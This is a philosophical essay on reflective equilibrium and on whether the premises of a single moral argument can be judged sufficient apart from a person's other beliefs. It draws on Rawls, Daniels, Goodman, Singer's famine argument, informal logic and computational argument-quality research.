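# Reflective equilibrium and the assessment of single moral arguments

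## What it means for premises to be enough for a moral conclusion

Reflective equilibrium is both a method for deciding what to believe about right and wrong and the state the method aims at. The American political philosopher John Rawls set it out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels later developed it. On their view, a person's moral beliefs are justified when her judgments about particular cases, her general principles and her wider theories about people and society fit together after reflection. A single argument is then one contribution among many. Practitioners of informal logic, the study of reasoning in public debate, law and other everyday settings, instead take arguments one at a time and ask whether the reasons offered are good enough for the claim. Much of moral philosophy takes the same approach, as does the branch of computer science that trains programs to score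 arguments.

Both approaches depend on an idea of when reasons are *enough*, but that idea differs between them. The difference is easy to miss because it shows up only when an argument looks flawless and its conclusion looks wrong.

### Premises, conclusions and validity

An argument has a conclusion (the claim someone argues for), one or more premises (the reasons given for it), and an inference (the step from the premises to the conclusion). Speakers often leave a premise out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives the example of someone who argues that George cannot be the murderer because the murderer was very strong. The conclusion doesn't follow without the further premise that George is not very strong. Whoever assesses the argument has to supply that premise first. The usual rule is the principle of charity, which is to choose the reading that makes the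 argument as credible as possible.

An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. "All promises bind, this is a promise, so this binds" is valid even when stated by someone who thinks many promises do not bind.

Most arguments outside mathematics are neither valid nor meant to be. A prosecutor points to a witness who saw the accused fire, a ballistics report that matches his gun, and a message in which he threatened the victim. Even together, these do not prove his guilt, but they may well be enough for a reasonable person to believe that he did it. Further information can remove or weaken the support that a premise gives without showing the premise to be false. Philosophers call such information a defeater. If it turns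 out that a thief took the gun a week before the killing, for example, the ballistics report is still accurate, but it is much weaker evidence against the accused.

### Three tests of an argument

If good arguments need not be valid, they must be judged by some other standard. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed one in their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), and most of the field adopted it in some form. The premises must be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient for it. A premise is relevant if it gives the conclusion any support, and the premises are sufficient if together they give it enough. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists the characteristic failure for each test: the problematic premise, the irrelevant reason and the hasty conclusion.

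Acceptability is the most awkward of the three tests. Trudy Govier, who also wrote a standard textbook, holds that a premise passes if it is reasonable for the person to whom the argument is addressed to accept it, a criterion that Allen (2013) examines at length. So the same premise might pass for one audience and fail for another. Johnson later added a separate demand that premises be true. The teaching notes in McMaster University's *Ralph Johnson* point out that "acceptable" can mean either "accepted" or "worthy of acceptance", and that Johnson fuses the two. Moral premises raise a further problem, because philosophers disagree about whether moral claims are true or false at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns to reasonableness instead, but acknowledges that this requires an account of when a moral judgment is reasonable. The three tests do not provide one. Looking back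 after thirty years in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair kept all three tests, but in what he called much-modified roles.

### Local and global sufficiency

Researchers who want computers to judge arguments have had to define these ideas precisely enough for people to apply them to thousands of texts. Most of them use the definitions that Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues drew from Johnson and Blair, Govier and others in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (2017). Wachsmuth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sufficiency.

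An argument has *local sufficiency* if its premises, together, "give enough support to make it rational to draw its conclusion". According to Gurcke, Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation*, the assessor assumes that the premises are acceptable and relevant, and considers what one could rationally conclude from them. How much support is enough depends on the case, particularly on how general the conclusion is. In their example of an insufficient argument, a student argues that governments should spend more on health education, citing the general remark that health brings happiness and one anti-smoking campaign in Turkey that helped some young people. One successful campaign is weak support for a policy addressed to governments everywhere.

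A longer stretch of argumentation, including whatever the author says to opponents, has *global sufficiency* if it adequately rebuts the counterarguments that one can anticipate. Wachsmuth and colleagues limit the requirement to these because of Blair's worry that the possible objections to a position may be endless, so that nobody could answer them all, while an author who answers only some seems to have stopped at an arbitrary point. Their definition follows a compromise by T. Edward Damer, a writer on fallacies. The term goes back to the 1994 edition of *Logical Self-Defense*, and Johnson's version was more demanding, since it required the arguer to deal with the standard objections, with rival positions, and with the consequences of her own view. Authors rarely manage even the weaker form. When three annotators scored 304 short debate texts for Wachsmuth and colleagues, only one text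 got the top mark for global sufficiency from a majority of them.

One of the examples in that paper is a moral argument that shows the difference between the two notions. Its premises are that everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and that executing a person violates that right. The unstated conclusion is that the death penalty is wrong. The argument has local sufficiency because its premises, if true, plainly support the conclusion. It lacks global sufficiency because it contains no reply to an opponent who says, for instance, that executions deter other murders and so save lives. An author could add a reply to this objection, and to several others, without changing the original premises.

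### Reflective equilibrium and acceptance in it

Suppose a reader finds no flaw in that longer, improved essay but, after thinking it over, still believes that some murderers deserve to die, and this belief fits with much else she thinks about responsibility and punishment. The essay's premises may be enough for its conclusion by both definitions above, but the standard of Rawls and Daniels also requires us to consider how that conclusion fits with her other beliefs.

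Their method starts from *considered judgments*, which are moral judgments, about single cases or general matters, that a person makes under conditions suited to judging well. She is informed and calm, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. She then looks for principles that would account for these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she may revise either. *Reflective equilibrium* is the state in which the two agree after she has revised each in light of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow from a wide form. In the narrow form, a person fits principles to her initial judgments, making only small corrections. In the wide form, which Rawls and Daniels favour, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from psychology, economics and other fields. Taken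 strictly, the wide form requires her to consider every principle that her judgments might plausibly fit, and Rawls wrote that "it is doubtful whether one can ever reach this state".

A conclusion has *acceptance in equilibrium*, for a given person, if it is among the beliefs she holds once she has reached reflective equilibrium. This is a fact about a conclusion and a person, and it need not match the quality of any particular argument for that conclusion. Suppose someone opposes the death penalty in full reflective equilibrium, and then hears a neighbour argue against it on the ground that hangmen dislike their work. The argument is hopeless, but she accepts its conclusion for other reasons, and rightly so by her own standards. The woman who read the improved essay is in the opposite position, since she has been given good argumentation for a conclusion that her settled beliefs may still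 exclude.

One reason to want the larger standard, even though the smaller ones are much easier to apply, is the regress problem. If a belief is justified only when another belief supports it, that other belief needs support too, and the chain never ends. Foundationalists end the chain with beliefs that need no further support. Coherentists say that support doesn't have to run in a line, because beliefs can support one another as members of a system. Most philosophers read reflective equilibrium as a coherentist method. Some see a modest foundationalism in it, because it depends on judgments that a person simply finds herself holding, even if she may later give up any one of them.

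The three tests of informal logic stop the regress by stipulation, without solving it, at whatever premises it is reasonable for the audience to accept. This is good enough for many purposes. Two people who agree that a bridge is unsafe, for example, can argue about whether to close it without settling the foundations of engineering. But in moral argument, people often disagree about the premises at which the regress is supposed to stop.

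### Singer's argument

A famous case shows how this happens. In November 1971 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer was writing about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people. By the figures he gives, it would have cost £464 million to keep them alive for a year, and the world had so far given about £65 million. The essay that came out of this, Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argues that people in rich countries do wrong when they spend money on luxuries that they could give to famine relief. In paraphrase:

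1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
2. If a person can prevent something very bad from happening without giving up anything morally significant, she ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving to famine relief the money they would otherwise spend on luxuries, such as new clothes that they do not need for warmth.
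4. To go without those luxuries is not to give up anything morally significant.
5. Therefore, people in rich countries ought to give that money to famine relief.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise. Singer prefers a stronger version, which requires a person to prevent what is bad unless she would have to sacrifice something of *comparable* moral importance, but he says that the weaker version is all he needs. He illustrates the premise with a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and ought to wade in and pull the child out, although it will muddy his clothes. The third premise is so obvious that it can go unstated, and University of Maryland's *Peter Singer*, a teaching outline of the essay, marks a version of it as implicit.

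The argument is valid, and it includes Singer's replies to objections as well as its numbered core. He says that distance makes no difference, since any principle of impartiality forbids us to discount people for being far away. He also says it doesn't matter that millions of others could help, just as a crowd of idle onlookers would not excuse the man at the pond. He examines one opposing argument in detail. It holds that if everyone in my circumstances gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees; that I have no reason to give more than others in the same circumstances; and that I therefore need give no more than £5. Singer grants that both premises are true, but the first describes what would happen if everyone gave, and the conclusion leaves out that condition even though not everyone will give. A reader can find this flaw in the link between premises and conclusion whatever she thinks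 about charity.

Singer's own argument has no flaw of that sort, but a reader can agree that it is valid and still think there is nothing wrong with buying a coat she does not strictly need. The argument links five claims, four premises and a conclusion, so there are thirty-two combinations of accepting or rejecting them. Validity excludes only the combination in which she accepts all four premises and rejects the conclusion, and leaves open which of the others she should move to. She may give up her view about the coat. She may equally reverse the argument and reason, also validly, that since buying the coat is not wrong and premises 1, 3 and 4 are true, premise 2 is false.

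Singer saw the first half of this clearly. He writes that how people judge has nothing to do with the validity of his conclusion, and that unless someone rejects the principle or shows the arguments to be unsound, "the conclusion must stand, however strange it appears". But the numbered steps do not show whether the strangeness of the conclusion is itself a reason to reject the principle, which is what the reader wants to know.

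To decide, she has to draw on her other beliefs. If she rejects premise 2, she has to explain the pond case, where the premise seemed to give the right answer. She might adopt a narrower principle that covers only nearby emergencies, but then she has to ask whether closeness could matter in that way, which depends on what she thinks about impartiality. She should also be suspicious of her judgment about the coat, because it serves her own interest and so doesn't meet the conditions for a considered judgment. This supports Singer's argument, but it doesn't show that her judgment is mistaken. A reader who doubts that relief money reaches the hungry will instead challenge premise 3, and one who thinks that a life without small pleasures is diminished will challenge premise 4.

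One could object that none of this bears on sufficiency, because Singer's premises are enough for his conclusion *if* one accepts them, and whether to accept them is a question of acceptability. Singer himself addresses the essay to people who accept certain assumptions, and tells those who do not think death by starvation bad that they "need read no further". This view keeps the two tests separate and lets a reader judge sufficiency from the text alone. But any valid argument then passes, including the one from the innocent coat to the falsehood of premise 2, so a verdict of "sufficient" does not help the reader choose between them. Local sufficiency is also defined by what it is *rational* to conclude, which raises the question of whose beliefs to reason from. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) holds that judgments of argument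 quality have no single correct answer, and that people with different values and experiences will give conflicting ones, at times even about the logic. That might be true of how people judge even if there is a correct answer.

When someone says a moral argument's premises are enough, is that a claim about the argument alone, or about the argument together with everything else a person believes?

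## The holist view: moral justification belongs to a whole set of beliefs

Holists about justification think that a moral belief gets its justification from its place in the whole set of a person's beliefs. They conclude that no one can tell whether an argument should change her mind without looking at the rest of what she believes. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, divide the view into two claims. The negative claim is that no moral belief has full justification unless it coheres with the person's other beliefs, moral and non-moral. The positive claim is that coherence of the right kind is enough. Someone who thinks justification requires both coherence and something else will accept the negative claim and reject the positive one. The negative claim is enough to support doubts about relying on single arguments.

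### Goodman on rules and inferences

The idea came into ethics from logic. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1955) asks what justifies an inference, starting with deduction. We justify a deductive inference by showing that it follows the rules, but the rules need justification too. Some philosophers had appealed to self-evident axioms and others to the nature of the human mind. Goodman argues instead that the rules are justified if they agree with the inferences that people actually make and are prepared to stand by. We amend a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend.

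Goodman admits that this looks flagrantly circular, since inferences justify rules and rules justify inferences, but he calls the circle virtuous. He compares it to writing a definition. A definition of "fish" has to cover most of the things that people call fish, or it isn't a definition of that word. Once we have a useful definition, we can use it to correct the usage it came from, and we stop calling whales fish. He thinks the same back-and-forth is all the justification that either the rules or the inferences need. He extends the account to predictions, where nobody has a settled list of rules.

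### Screening judgments and fitting principles

Rawls had already been working on something similar for ethics in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), where he likens the subject to the study of inductive logic. Inductive logicians look for reasonable criteria for judging how far evidence supports a theory, and Rawls looks for reasonable principles for deciding between people's competing interests.

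The procedure starts by choosing whose judgments to use. In this paper, Rawls defines a competent judge as someone of normal intelligence who knows the ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case, has an open mind, and can imagine other people's interests as vividly as her own. He does not define competence by the principles a judge accepts, because he wants to use competent judges to test principles.

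Their judgments then have to pass seven tests. The judge must face no consequences from her decision and must not stand to gain by it. The conflict of interests must be actual, not hypothetical. She must have looked into the facts and heard everyone's side. She must feel certain of her judgment. Other competent judges, at other times, must decide similar cases the same way. Finally, she must not have reached her judgment by consciously applying an ethical principle, since a principle would pass too easily if we tested it on judgments it had produced.

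These tests exclude judgments that matter to the dispute over Singer's famine argument. The judgment about the drowning child fails because the case is imaginary, and the reader's judgment that she may buy a coat fails because she wants the coat. Rawls later relaxed the tests. The revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) still requires confidence, calm and no personal stake, but it does not ban hypothetical cases. By 1974, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also admitted considered judgments at every level of generality, from particular situations to first principles. So a reader who finds Singer's second premise compelling in its own right can count it as a considered judgment, alongside her judgment about the pond.

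Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, rejects even the looser screen because it leaves out judgments in which a person has little confidence. Suppose two principles, P and Q, give different answers in ten cases. I mildly favour P's answer in nine and am completely confident of Q's answer in the tenth. If only confident judgments count, Q wins, although P does better in nine cases. Knight would include the weak judgments and sort them out at later stages, which seems right if the aim is to find out what a person's views as a whole support.

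The next step is to look for principles that would yield these judgments. Rawls compares this to writing a grammar. Native speakers can tell a well-formed sentence from a malformed one without being able to state the rules. A linguist who states them may need concepts that no speaker has heard of. Moral principles may likewise go well beyond the precepts people quote to each other.

The fit is never perfect, so the person has to revise something. Here ethics differs from grammar, because Rawls lets a principle override the judgments it was meant to describe. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* gives the example of people who blame others for character traits that those others could not have changed even if they had chosen to. When someone points out that this conflicts with a rule they also accept, they often decide the blame was mistaken. Rawls thinks it desirable, though not essential,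 that they can also explain the error, for instance as the result of a false belief or a bias.

*A Theory of Justice* makes the same adjustments using an imaginary choice, the original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in society. If the resulting principles clash with our considered judgments, we can change either the conditions of the choice or the judgments. Some judgments, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, are "provisional fixed points" that any theory should fit, though even these remain open to revision. We are much less sure how wealth should be distributed, so there we may reasonably let the principles guide our judgments. Rawls describes the justification of the resulting theory as "the mutual support of many considerations", so the theory does not rest on any single starting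 point.

### Daniels's three sets of beliefs

A slaveholder could judge calmly that slavery is permissible, find a principle about natural inferiority that yields this judgment, resolve a few inconsistencies, and reach a stable fit between his judgments and his principles. He would then be in narrow reflective equilibrium. *The Wide and Narrow of Reflective Equilibrium* (Holmgren, 1989), quoting Daniels, describes this as an ordered pair of the considered moral judgments that a person accepts at a given time and a set of principles that systematises them economically.

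Daniels (1996), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, first published in 1979, argues that if a moral theory contains only judgments and principles, we seem to have to privilege one of them, by treating the judgments as intuitions or the principles as self-evident. He finds neither option attractive. He also argues that consistency between the judgments and principles is not enough, since the judgments may only reflect a person's class, culture, self-interest or some accident of history.

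Daniels's remedy is to add a third set of beliefs. The method then seeks coherence among (a) considered moral judgments, (b) moral principles and (c) relevant background theories, in the wording that Cunningham (2014) quotes from the 1979 paper in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium*. A person can begin with any of them and move between them in any order. The background theories supply arguments for and against rival principles, and Daniels requires that they have some support apart from the judgments that the principles were fitted to. The slaveholder will now have to give up his principle, because it conflicts with what we know from biology and history about human differences.

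Background theories can also be philosophical. Rawls assumes that persons are fundamentally separate, so that a benefit to one does not make up for a harm to another. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between persons matter less than Rawls assumes, which makes it easier to justify offsetting one person's loss against another's gain, as utilitarians do. Two people could therefore agree about every particular case they have considered and still have reason to prefer different principles, because they disagree about what a person is.

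Kauppinen and Hirvelä work through an example in which all three sets change. Their imaginary inquirer, Oona, wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She first sets aside her belief that the American economic system is unjust, because she suspects this belief may come from envy of the super-rich. She still believes that hard work deserves a reward, that taxes should provide a good life for everyone, and that respect for people means leaving their economic choices alone unless they choose to harm others. She also believes that determinism is true and that it rules out moral responsibility.

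Oona compares two principles. The first is that society should maximise total well-being, which fits well with her determinism if she gives up her beliefs about desert and respect. The second is that everyone should have fair and equal access to social advantage, under rules that do the most for the worst-off. It preserves more of her moral beliefs but conflicts with her determinism. Oona is surer of her ethics than of her metaphysics, so she is willing to revise her metaphysics. She then finds that the conflict is smaller than it looked, because people can be entitled to what they earn without deserving it. She adopts the second principle, replacing "deserve" with "entitled", and decides that taxes should pay for education and healthcare, but not for a good life for all.

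Later holists developed different parts of this picture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Brink's 1989 book says that the things that make a system of beliefs coherent include logical, probabilistic and explanatory relations, as well as a person's beliefs about how reliable her own moral beliefs are. Catherine Elgin was more worried that coherence is too easy to achieve, since people can always make a system coherent by ignoring whatever does not fit. In 1996 she argued, for this reason, that beliefs with some initial plausibility have a presumption in their favour.

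There is some dispute about whether Rawls himself meant the method to justify anything. *A Theory of Justice* provisionally presents moral theory as an attempt to describe our sense of justice. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* contrasts Rawls's partly psychological account with Daniels's deliberately non-psychological one. The difference matters for single arguments because, if equilibrium only describes what a person is committed to, we learn something about her when a conclusion doesn't fit her outlook, but we get no reason to think the argument has gone wrong. The holist case therefore needs Daniels's reading, which most later philosophers have adopted.

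### Whether the method only preserves what people already think

Michael DePaul (1993) answered the worry that a method which starts from a person's own convictions and adjusts them to fit one another will only return a tidier version of them. He distinguished two versions of the method. In the conservative version, a person revises her judgments only when they conflict, and she chooses which to give up by how strongly she was committed to each at the outset. Knight quotes DePaul's remark that once she has made her initial judgments, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. In the radical version, she may change any judgment on reflection, however sure of it she was at the start. She may even undergo something like a conversion, as people have after reading Marx or Nietzsche.

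Knight sides with DePaul. The conservative version assumes that we have as much moral truth at the start of an inquiry as we will ever have, and there seems to be little reason to believe that. Like DePaul, he also allows experiences other than arguments to change our moral judgments. A middle-class white man who watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women may come to judge differently, and Knight thinks this can be a legitimate correction to a narrow upbringing even if the film contains no philosophy.

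The texts support the radical reading. Rawls says that in the wide form of the method a person's sense of justice may undergo "a radical shift", and that this is the form that concerns moral philosophy. The reply therefore answers the charge that people cannot escape their starting points. It doesn't show that they usually will, and Rawls leaves open whether our initial judgments affect where we end up.

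The reply also makes it much less clear which belief a person should give up when beliefs conflict, which is one reason critics have called the method empty. The conservative version gives fairly definite instructions, because initial confidence settles every conflict. Elgin's presumption in favour of initially plausible beliefs is a reasonable middle course, because it allows a person to give up any belief but requires a reason for doing so.

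If initial confidence settles everything, an argument like Singer's can only draw a reader's attention to a conflict between his principle and her belief that she has a right to buy the coat. How she responds depends on which of the two she was already surer of. On the radical version, reading about the pond can change what she is sure of.

### From the method to doubt about single arguments

Rawls writes near the end of *A Theory of Justice* that "mere proof is not justification". In a passage Cunningham quotes at length, he says that a proof becomes a justification when both sides recognise its starting points, or when its conclusions are so comprehensive and compelling that they persuade us to accept the premises. In the second case, the conclusions support the premises, and a reader who checked only whether the premises support the conclusions would miss this.

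Neither Rawls nor Daniels turned this into a numbered argument against judging arguments singly, but one can reconstruct it from what they say:

1. A valid argument rules out only one thing, which is accepting all its premises while rejecting its conclusion.
2. So a person who meets a valid argument may either accept the conclusion or give up a premise.
3. Which of these is reasonable depends on how each would fit with her other beliefs.
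4. So the argument alone does not settle what she should believe.
5. So whether the premises are sufficient for the conclusion is not a property of the argument alone.

Singer's argument illustrates the first four steps. He concludes that people have a duty to give the money they would spend on luxuries to famine relief. Someone who denies that duty can accept his premises about suffering, the power to help and the insignificance of luxuries, and conclude instead that his principle about preventing what is very bad is false.

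Both arguments are valid and share three premises. They differ in which of two incompatible claims they keep, Singer's principle or the ordinary view that luxuries are permissible.

A reader who reasons from the principle to the conclusion can point out that the principle explains her judgments about the pond and many other rescues. She can also explain the ordinary view as a product of self-interest, and Rawls says that people are especially likely to revise a judgment when they find this kind of explanation for it.

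Someone who rejects Singer's principle because she rejects his conclusion may be biased by self-interest if she considers only her own spending. To avoid this, she can ask whether a nurse in another city did wrong by buying a concert ticket last week. If she thinks the nurse did nothing wrong, and thinks the same about people who buy birthday presents and holidays, then Singer's principle conflicts with a large family of her judgments. Those judgments may also fit a background theory that morality must leave people room for lives of their own. She still has to explain, without relying on Singer's principle, why we must save the drowning child in his pond example.

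Background theories about psychology could help either side. In a 2005 essay, Singer argued that some of our strongest moral reactions are evolved emotional responses to the kinds of situations our ancestors faced, and that this gives us no reason to trust them. On that theory, a reader might dismiss her lack of concern for distant refugees, since her ancestors could never help people a continent away. But a child drowning in front of her is the kind of emergency they did face, so the theory also weakens her judgment about the pond, and with it some of the support for Singer's principle. Neither reader has made a logical mistake, but one may still be more reasonable than the other, and to find out which, we have to compare these further beliefs.

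### How well the steps hold up

The first step is true by the definition of validity, although it makes valid arguments sound weaker than they are. People believe things with more or less confidence, and if an argument is valid, a reader's doubt about the conclusion cannot be greater than her doubts about the premises added together. If she is 95 per cent confident of each of Singer's four premises, she must be at least 80 per cent confident of his conclusion. If she is only 10 per cent confident of the conclusion, her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 90 per cent. Many readers who dismiss the essay probably violate this limit, though it does not determine which premise they should doubt.

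The second step says that a person may give up a premise. Logic always permits this, but it might not be reasonable. For example, it would be unreasonable for someone to deny that starvation is bad in order to justify keeping her coat. Some philosophers also hold that certain moral beliefs are self-evident or rest on a kind of moral perception. If every premise of an argument were like that, giving one up would be irrational whatever else a person believed. The second step therefore holds only for arguments with at least one premise that a reasonable person could doubt. Singer's argument has such a premise, as do almost all the moral arguments that people actually debate.

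The argument depends mostly on the third step, which holists have usually defended by comparison with science. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction, a physicist needs many other assumptions, such as assumptions about her instruments. If the prediction fails, she learns only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. In the 1950s the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all our beliefs, and held that we can keep any statement if we change enough of the others.

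The standard illustration comes from astronomy. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they tried the same move and named the missing planet Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist. The fault lay in Newton's theory, which Einstein's replaced. The two failed predictions had the same logical form, so the astronomers could not have known from logic alone to respond to them differently.

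The parallel with ethics is close here. *Non-Foundationalism, Holism and Considered Moral Judgements* (1996), a dissertation defending reflective equilibrium, traces the method partly to Rawls's references to Goodman and Quine. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* says that if Rawls's scheme does not hold together, we might rethink our moral intuitions, the description of the original position, or the principles of justice. Rawls warns that we may learn from a counterexample only what we already know, "namely that our theory is wrong somewhere". He adds that all theories presumably are, and that we want to know which is the best approximation overall. A counterexample is a short valid argument against a theory, so his warning applies to refuting moral views one argument at a time.

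The comparison fails because moral judgments are probably less independent of theory than scientific observations are, as Holmgren notes Daniels himself suggested. Someone who measures the position of Mercury gets much the same result whichever theory of gravity she prefers. Rawls says that a theory of justice can be checked against a definite class of facts, but he identifies these as our considered judgments *in reflective equilibrium*, that is, after we have adjusted them. Astronomers can also explain why telescopes locate planets reliably, whereas Richard Brandt, a utilitarian critic of Rawls, complained that nobody has given a reason to think that confidence in a moral belief is a sign of its credibility.

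Holists can fall back on Rawls's 1951 comparison between ethics and inductive logic. We criticise and improve our standards of inference even though we have no instrument for observing which inferences are good. Rawls also offered a counterpart to successful prediction. A principle gains credit if it resolves new or disputed cases in a way that competent judges accept after discussion. This is weaker support than finding Neptune where astronomers had calculated it would be, since the judges might agree because of a shared upbringing.

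These difficulties count against the idea that fit is *all* that makes a revision reasonable. The third step requires only that fit make some difference, which someone who believes in self-evident moral truths can usually grant. The fourth step requires even less. If fit made no difference, and a reader should simply follow whichever of her beliefs is most credible in itself, she still could not tell from the numbered premises which belief that is. So an opponent of holism can accept the fourth step too, because validity does not guarantee true premises.

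The fifth step does not follow from the fourth. An exchange rate is a fact about two currencies only, even though a traveller cannot work out from it alone how much money she has. Similarly, how strongly some premises would support a conclusion if they were true might be a fact about the premises and the conclusion only, even though nobody can decide what to believe from that fact alone. Goodman draws this distinction. He holds that the rules of logic are justified by their fit with our practice as a whole, but that once we have them, we can certify a particular deduction without knowing anything about its subject matter.

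A holist has to add a premise to reach the fifth step. She could say that premises are sufficient only if they settle what a person should believe. But then hardly any argument has sufficient premises, and she has changed the meaning of "sufficient", because local sufficiency takes the premises for granted. Or she could say that the same true premises give strong support against one background and weak support against another. This cannot happen with a valid argument like Singer's, because no belief about coats or ponds changes whether his conclusion follows from his premises. It does seem to happen in the prosecutor's case, where news that a thief took the gun leaves the ballistics report true but makes it much weaker evidence. The prosecutor's argument is not valid, though, so a holist cannot derive this variation in support from a first step about validity.

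## The argument-by-argument view: support can be judged from premises and conclusion

Someone who rejects holism can concede that no single argument settles what a person ought to believe. She only has to insist that how well the premises support the conclusion is a separate question, which we can answer by looking at the premises and the conclusion. Teachers marking essays and referees reviewing papers mostly work this way, and there are better reasons for it than convenience.

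### Supposing the premises true

On this view, an assessor supposes that the premises are true and asks how strongly they would then favour the conclusion. That strength is the argument's *conditional support*. She doesn't have to believe the premises, and she can ignore her own opinion of the conclusion. An atheist can see that "God forbids lending at interest, and whatever God forbids is wrong, so lending at interest is wrong" is a better argument than "God forbids lending at interest, so bankers should pay more tax". People with very different moral outlooks often agree about what follows from what, and without some such agreement they could hardly argue with each other.

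For valid arguments the test is completely secure. If there is no possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, a further premise cannot create one, because it only narrows down the situations to consider. Logicians call this property monotonicity:

If P₁, …, Pₙ entail C, then P₁, …, Pₙ and X together entail C, whatever X is.

X may even contradict one of the premises. Suppose X is the claim that going without luxuries means giving up something morally significant, and we add it to Singer's famine argument. His conclusion still follows from the enlarged set of premises, although nobody could consistently accept all of them. Someone who comes to believe X has a reason to reject a premise but no reason to doubt the inference.

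Defeasible arguments are not monotonic, because a defeater can remove their support. In the stolen gun case, suppose a detective thinks the accused is 90 per cent likely to be guilty, given that the bullet came from his gun, and lowers the figure to 5 per cent when she hears about the thief.

A defender of the argument-by-argument view has a good reply, which is that the two figures belong to different arguments, one with a single premise and one with two. The news about the thief doesn't change the support in the shorter argument, but it gives the detective a reason to stop relying on that argument. The economist John Maynard Keynes took a similar view of all evidence in 1921, describing probability as a logical relation between evidence and a hypothesis. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later added that a person applying such relations to decide what to believe must use all the evidence she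 has. Her other beliefs then affect which argument she should rely on, but not how strong each argument is.

It is hard to say where the 90 per cent comes from. The detective assumed much that her premise doesn't mention, such as that people usually keep hold of their own guns. If she had to set aside every belief except the premise, it's unclear what figure she would reach, or whether she would reach one at all. Keynes's critic Frank Ramsey said he could not perceive the relations Keynes described, and Carnap found that many different measures of support were mathematically acceptable. I think the reply succeeds only in part. Conditional support in a defeasible argument is fixed once we also fix the ordinary assumptions that go with it.

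Making every argument valid would only move the problem from the inference to the premises. If the detective added the premise "if the bullet came from his gun, he is guilty", no further information could weaken the inference, but she would doubt the new premise as much as she had doubted the original inference.

Adding premises can't explain support in general. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 story, a tortoise accepts two premises but refuses to draw the conclusion that obviously follows. Achilles gets him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise still asks why he should draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise, and so on without end. Plumer argues in *Carroll's Regress Times Three* (2023) that similar regresses threaten all three tests of informal logic (acceptability, relevance and sufficiency), and that they arise needlessly,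 when someone confuses a test of the argument with part of its content. This helps the argument-by-argument view, because the sufficiency of premises is a relation between them and the conclusion, and a person doesn't have to list it among her reasons.

### Premises that need no argument

Conditional support gives a reader no reason to accept or reject the premises. Holists say she must judge them by the rest of her beliefs. Intuitionists in ethics think some moral claims are credible without being inferred from anything. If they are right, support can run in one direction only, from those claims to whatever follows from them.

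In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick set four strict conditions for accepting a claim as self-evident. The claim must be clear and precise, it must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, it must not conflict with other claims that pass, and people who are equally able to judge must not reject it. Sidgwick thought that the rules of everyday morality, such as keeping promises, fail these conditions, often because people stop agreeing about a rule once someone makes it precise. He thought that a few abstract principles pass, including the principle that, from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good is more important than anyone else's.

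Later intuitionists have required less for justification. Robert Audi calls a claim self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify someone in believing it. Such understanding may take long reflection, so people can dispute a self-evident claim without being stupid or dishonest. Michael Huemer holds that if a claim seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it unless she has grounds for doubting it. Neither view requires accepting common opinion, and Huemer argues that intuitionists may, and probably should, reject many widely held moral beliefs.

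Singer used Sidgwick against Rawls in a 1974 article, *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium*. He asked why anyone should treat the moral judgments we happen to make as fixed points for testing theories. In a passage Weissbord quotes in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*, Singer suggests assuming instead that our judgments probably come from "discarded religious systems", warped views about sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive. He also charged Rawls with subjectivism. If the test of a moral theory is its fit with considered judgments, and two societies have different ones, then different theories may be valid for each and neither society is wrong. Weissbord thinks the charge underrates the original position, since people there cannot tailor principles to their own circumstances. But this reply doesn't fully answer Singer, because Rawls also adjusts the original position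 until its results fit considered judgments.

In his 2005 essay *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer argues that the comparison with science fails. A scientific theory has to explain observations, and a scientist can't discard an observation without explaining how the error arose. A moral theory is meant to tell us what we ought to do, not to explain why people judge as they do. It could therefore conflict with all our ordinary moral judgments and still be better than a rival that matched them. On this view, if the reader finds it strange that she may not buy a coat, her reaction reflects her upbringing and is no evidence about whether Singer's principle is true.

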